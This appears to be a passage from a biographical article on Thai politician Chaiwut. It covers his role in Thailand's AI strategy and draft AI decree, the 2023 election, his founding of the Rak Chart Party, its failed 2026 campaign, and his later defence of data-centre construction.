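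Prayut chaired the committee's first meeting on 8 December 2022, eight days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The committee approved two measures, according to *Prime Minister chairs the first meeting of National AI Committee*, an account by NSTDA, the state science agency to which NECTEC belongs. One was a plan to train at least 13,500 people a year, from researchers and developers to workers in other professions who needed basic AI skills. At that rate Thailand would pass its target of 30,000 in less than three years, which suggests that many of those counted towards it would have only basic training. Prayut wanted 200 to 300 of the 30,000 to be experts, according to The Nation's *Prayut kickstarts Thailand’s AI mission to boost economy by THB48bn* (2022).

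The other measure was a central platform offering AI services to all sectors. It would run on the government's data centre and cloud service, which came under Chaiwut's ministry. Prayut assigned workforce training to the higher education ministry and said he would review progress every six months.

Chaiwut's clearest formal role in the strategy was as head of one of its two sponsoring ministries. He did not chair the national committee. The Nation named the foreign minister, the head of the conglomerate Charoen Pokphand and the director of the Digital Government Development Agency among those at the committee's first meeting, but did not mention Chaiwut. He may still have attended, but the available accounts give more prominence to Prayut and NECTEC's researchers.

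### Draft rules on AI

Agencies under Chaiwut were also working on the law that the strategy called for. In October 2022 the Office of the National Digital Economy and Society Commission, part of his ministry, asked for public comments on a draft royal decree about businesses that provide AI services. The law firm Tilleke & Gibbins, in *Key Concerns and Provisions in Thailand’s Draft AI Regulation* (2023), explained that the draft focused on risks to public health, safety and freedoms, and emphasised risk assessments, reporting requirements and specific measures to reduce those risks.

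In the same month, NECTEC completed a study for the Electronic Transactions Development Agency, another body under the digital ministry. NECTEC's report (2022) explained how AI systems work and proposed draft criteria for assessing programs that use them. The two projects complemented each other, because a regulator that demands a risk assessment also needs a way to examine the product.

The draft decree had not become law when Chaiwut left office in September 2023. Officials were still discussing the basic approach after the European Union reached a provisional agreement on its AI Act that December. In The Nation's *Does Thailand Need to Regulate Artificial Intelligence?*, Chaichana Mitrpant, head of the Electronic Transactions Development Agency, said self-regulation was enough in some cases but others might need a law. The strategy had set a 2027 deadline for a law. Companies had no binding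 AI rules to follow during Chaiwut's term, and the draft mainly showed them what the state might later require.

Chaiwut's own views on AI policy are hard to determine. His recorded remarks on technology mostly concern fake news, satellites, spyware and fraud, and the views in the strategy and the draft decree are those of the institutions that wrote them. A long Bangkok Post feature on ChatGPT in early 2023 included a photograph of him visiting the Thammasat AI Center, which worked to improve conditions for AI in Thailand, but did not quote him. It quoted academics and technology entrepreneurs on cheating, copyright, job losses and the high cost of building AI tools that worked well in Thai.

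## Leaving office in 2023 and founding a new party

Chaiwut spent his last five months at the digital ministry as a caretaker. Prayut dissolved the House on 20 March 2023, three days before its four-year term was due to end. This helped politicians who wanted to change parties, because candidates must have belonged to a party for only 30 days before an election that follows a dissolution, compared with 90 days after a full term. Prayut had already moved to a new party, United Thai Nation, leaving Palang Pracharath to Prawit, and Chaiwut stayed with Prawit.

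### The caretaker months and the 2023 election

Under the 2017 constitution, ministers stay in office after a dissolution until a new cabinet is sworn in, but with reduced powers. They may not approve projects that commit the next government, unless the annual budget already includes them. They need the Election Commission's consent to appoint or transfer officials, or to spend the emergency reserve. They also may not use state staff or resources in ways that could affect the election.

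These limits apply mainly to new commitments, and a caretaker government can still enforce existing law. It could therefore block the website of the hacker 9Near, which it had done by 1 April. It was much less likely to complete a new measure such as the draft decree on AI.

Move Forward won the most seats at the election on 14 May but was "prevented from forming a government", according to DW's *Banned Thai opposition party relaunches with new name* (2024). The junta-appointed senators could still vote on the prime minister, and most refused to back the party's leader. Pheu Thai then formed a coalition with several former opponents, including Palang Pracharath and United Thai Nation. Its candidate, Srettha Thavisin, became prime minister on 22 August. Prasert Jantararuangtong of Pheu Thai, who had been deputy transport minister a decade earlier, took over the digital ministry from Chaiwut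 on 1 September. The caretaker period had lasted 165 days, nearly a fifth of Chaiwut's time as minister.

Chaiwut did not return to the House. His brother held Sing Buri's only constituency, so his realistic route was the party list. Palang Pracharath won only one list seat, which went to Prawit. Accounts of Chaiwut's career do not confirm that he was on the 2023 list, and Thairath's campaign profile omits that election.

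A change in the voting system helps explain why the party did so badly on the list. Voters cast a single ballot in 2019, but in 2023 they cast two, one for a constituency candidate and one for a party, with the party vote deciding 100 seats. Palang Pracharath's constituency candidates received about 4.2 million votes, but its list received only about 540,000. Many people were evidently willing to support a politician they knew without supporting the party. This helped Chotiwut in Sing Buri but not list candidates like his brother. The party fell from 116 seats in 2019 to 40 in 2023.

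### Palang Pracharath under Prawit, 2023 to 2025

Palang Pracharath stayed in government after September 2023 but no longer held the digital ministry. Thammanat, who had quarrelled with Chaiwut in 2022, had rejoined the party before the election and became agriculture minister. Chaiwut received no cabinet post.

The coalition changed again in August 2024, when the Constitutional Court removed Srettha and Pheu Thai chose Paetongtarn Shinawatra, Thaksin's daughter, to replace him. *Thamanat's Past Comes Back to Haunt Him* (Tomas, 2024) reports that Thammanat threatened to leave Palang Pracharath after the party left him off its proposed list of ministers. Pheu Thai kept Thammanat's faction in the coalition and dropped Prawit's. In December, Thammanat and his allies left for another party, Kla Tham. By April 2025, Palang Pracharath had 20 MPs and sat in opposition, according to the chart *Number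 of Political Parties and MPs in the 26th House* (Uthanasap, 2025).

Chaiwut remained in Prawit's half of the party and had risen to deputy leader by the time he left, according to Thairath Online's *Chaiwat Plans Big* (2025), which uses a spelling of his name found on some of the newspaper's English pages. His day-to-day work in these years is poorly documented. The position had lost much of its value, because the party that had been able to make him a minister in 2021 was by 2025 a small party with one list seat, held by its leader.

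### The launch of the Rak Chart Party

On 10 December 2025 Chaiwut launched the Rak Chart ("Love the Nation") Party outside a coffee shop in central Bangkok. The party called itself a political start-up. Thairath Online's *Chaiwat Launches Rak Chart Party Promoting Startup Political Party Image* (2025) describes a parade of tuk-tuks, a beauty blogger among the guests and a host with 4.7 million TikTok followers. Chaiwut ate a boiled egg on stage as a symbol of sufficiency. He said he had no financial backers, because if he were beholden to them he could not truly serve the people.

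He also complained that in more than 20 years in politics he had kept seeing the same people in charge, often relatives in different parties, and that this had held the country back. His own family fits that description, since his brother won Sing Buri for Bhumjaithai two months later while Chaiwut led a rival party.

An election was already approaching when the party launched. Bhumjaithai's leader, Anutin Charnvirakul, had become prime minister in September 2025, leading a minority government, on a promise to dissolve the House within about four months. He dissolved it on 12 December, two days after the launch and earlier than most parties expected.

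Chaiwut gave his fullest explanation for leaving Palang Pracharath in an interview on 27 December, the first day of candidate registration. He said that young people in the older parties had little role and struggled to get work done, so he wanted a party where they could work together. He had told Prawit of his plan before leaving. Rumours about Prawit's health were circulating, but Chaiwut said they had nothing to do with his decision, according to Thairath Online's *Chaiwut Reveals New Party Formation Unrelated to Uncle Poms Health Issues* (2025). ("Uncle Pom" is Prawit's nickname.) Chaiwut acknowledged that Prawit had visibly been in poor health when they worked together, and said Prawit had given him no advice on the new party.

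Most of the new party's officers were newcomers to national politics, and one executive was an actor, which supports the first part of this account. But Chaiwut also had a practical reason to leave Palang Pracharath, which could expect to win very few list seats, while at Rak Chart he was to be first on the list.

### The campaign of early 2026

The early dissolution left Rak Chart 17 days between its launch and the start of registration. The party introduced 23 candidates for Bangkok's 33 constituencies on 25 December and two days later had 30 ready to register. Chaiwut said it had fewer candidates in the rest of the country because there had been no time to prepare. The Election Commission gave the party number 35 on a list ballot of 57 parties.

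Rak Chart, which could nominate up to three people for prime minister, named Jade Donavanik (also spelled Jes Thonawanik) first and Chaiwut second. Jade, a constitutional lawyer and former law dean, had advised the committee that drafted the constitution. He did not stand for a House seat. According to Thairath, Chaiwut had initially asked him to advise the party's younger members, who were committed but inexperienced. The nominations were largely symbolic, because the House can consider only candidates from parties with at least 25 MPs, or 5 per cent of its members.

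The party campaigned mainly on patriotism, clean politics and opposition to cash handouts, with the slogan "Because loving the nation is not just words". Thairath Online's *Chaiwut Leads Rakchat Party to Launch New Generation Candidates for Bangkok MPs* (2025) reports promises to work on local problems to a published timetable, give workers and small traders fairer access to opportunities, and return more of the country's wealth to households and communities. These were statements of principle, without costs or draft laws. The party also extended its nationalism to foreign policy, warning a week before the vote that "U.S. imperialism" could consume Thailand, according to Thairath Online's *Rak Chart Party Declares Patriotism Is Not Mere Rhetoric* (2026). Fighting on the Cambodian border in December had made patriotism a strong theme for larger parties too, which probably made it harder for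 a new party to stand out.

Chaiwut said he would rather bring good and capable people into politics than offer populist payments. In the 2023 election, Pheu Thai had promised 10,000 baht to nearly every adult, and Palang Pracharath, Chaiwut's party at the time, had campaigned on raising a monthly welfare payment to 700 baht.

The campaign's most specific claims were about vote-buying. At a Bangkok market in January, Jade said that parties or their backers might be putting as much as 100 billion baht into local areas. He also cited rumours of cash withdrawals of more than 160 billion baht, and concluded that up to 200 billion baht could be in circulation. The Nation reported that he put the price of a vote at up to 7,500 baht in Bangkok and an average of 3,000 to 5,000 baht in the provinces. He said the money came from illegal businesses and online scammers.

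Vote-buying is an old problem in Thailand, but these numbers are hard to believe. At the provincial prices he quoted, 200 billion baht would pay 40 million to 67 million people, and Thailand had 52.9 million registered voters. Jade cited "intelligence reports" and the fact that no bank had denied the rumours.

Chaiwut criticised the Election Commission, saying that everyone except the Commission knew about electoral fraud and that it had caught only minor offences, such as candidates paying for feasts. He wanted it to issue "red cards", which disqualify a candidate, as soon as it had reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. Chaiwut himself had been banned in 2008 over a colleague's electoral fraud. Rak Chart said it had no money to hand out and could afford few billboards.

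Jade also attacked parties that, in his words, relied on popularity while hiding a plan to amend the first two chapters of the constitution, which cover the form of the state and the monarchy. He was evidently referring to the People's Party, the successor to Move Forward. Chaiwut had made a very similar charge against the student protesters in 2020.

Technology played a small part in the campaign, considering that the party's leader had been digital minister. At the launch, party members listed digital crime and scammers among the problems the government had failed to solve, and Jade mentioned scammers again when he discussed vote-buying. Reports of the platform include no policy on AI, data protection or online speech.

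### The result and the party since

Rak Chart won no seats in the election of 8 February 2026. The People's Party won all 33 constituencies in Bangkok, where Rak Chart had concentrated its candidates, according to the Election Commission's *Results of the Election of 396 Constituency MPs* (2026). With 85 per cent of the list votes counted that night, Thairath Online's *Chaiwut, Dr. Ae, Jatuporn Fail to Secure Party-List MP Seats* (2026) reported that Chaiwut had not won a seat. None of the 100 list MPs the Commission certified on 4 March came from his party.

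Chaiwut's new party, Rak Chart, won no list seats in 2026, so it must have received fewer than 141,082 votes (0.39 per cent), the smallest total that earned one. Thailand gives each party one list seat for every full share of the vote, about 350,000 votes that year, and then awards the leftover seats to the parties with the largest remainders, which allows very small parties to win a seat. The party that won a seat with 141,082 votes was Palang Pracharath, which Chaiwut had left because it offered young people too little. As a small established party, it had an advantage in name recognition, which Chaiwut himself had acknowledged as a strength of the older parties.

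On election night, before the result was clear, he and Jade thanked voters and said they wanted to be the "pure water" that drives out the polluted water in politics. Jade said the party would continue whether or not it won seats, according to Thairath Online's *Rakchat Party Affirms Ideology of Pure Water Drives Out Polluted Water* (2026).

Bhumjaithai came first with 192 seats, and Anutin formed a coalition of about 300. In Thairath Online's *Chaiwat Confident in Anutins Stable Government* (2026), Chaiwut predicted a stable government facing the strongest opposition in many years, which he thought would be good for parliament. He urged Anutin to keep his campaign promise to make people richer and questioned whether it was a real policy or a slogan.

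The party has continued to organise outside parliament. On 28 April Chaiwut chaired a meeting of about 300 members in north-eastern Khon Kaen province. They were mostly concerned about fuel prices and the cost of living, according to Thairath Online's *Rakchat Party Holds General Meeting* (2026). He said the party would recruit members and build networks in every province before the next election. At the end of September its younger members took supplies by boat to a flooded Bangkok housing estate, the newspaper Daily News reported.

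On 5 September 2026, while still party leader, Chaiwut defended the construction of data centres, which had met opposition on environmental grounds. In a statement reported by the business newspaper Krungthep Turakij, he said the country needed them for AI and the wider digital economy, and that some secret and security data had to stay in Thailand. He said a shared health cloud, for example, would let patients use any hospital without starting their medical records again.

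Chaiwut said that as minister he had tried to attract data centres from Microsoft, Apple, Amazon and Alibaba. The dates partly support this, as Alibaba's cloud business opened a Thai data centre in 2022 and Amazon announced a large investment that October. Microsoft did not announce its plans for a Thai data centre region until May 2024, under Srettha. Both governments could reasonably claim some credit, since such projects take years to negotiate and build.

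Chaiwut accused some politicians of turning the environmental objections to data centres into drama and warned that talk of delaying construction could drive investors to other countries. The objections included pollution from the diesel generators that data centres keep for power cuts. He called the generators a separate matter, which the energy ministry and the energy regulator already supervised under the law. But large data centres normally have backup power, so a decision to build one is also a decision about its generators, and having a regulator does not ensure that the limits are strict enough for the people who live nearby.
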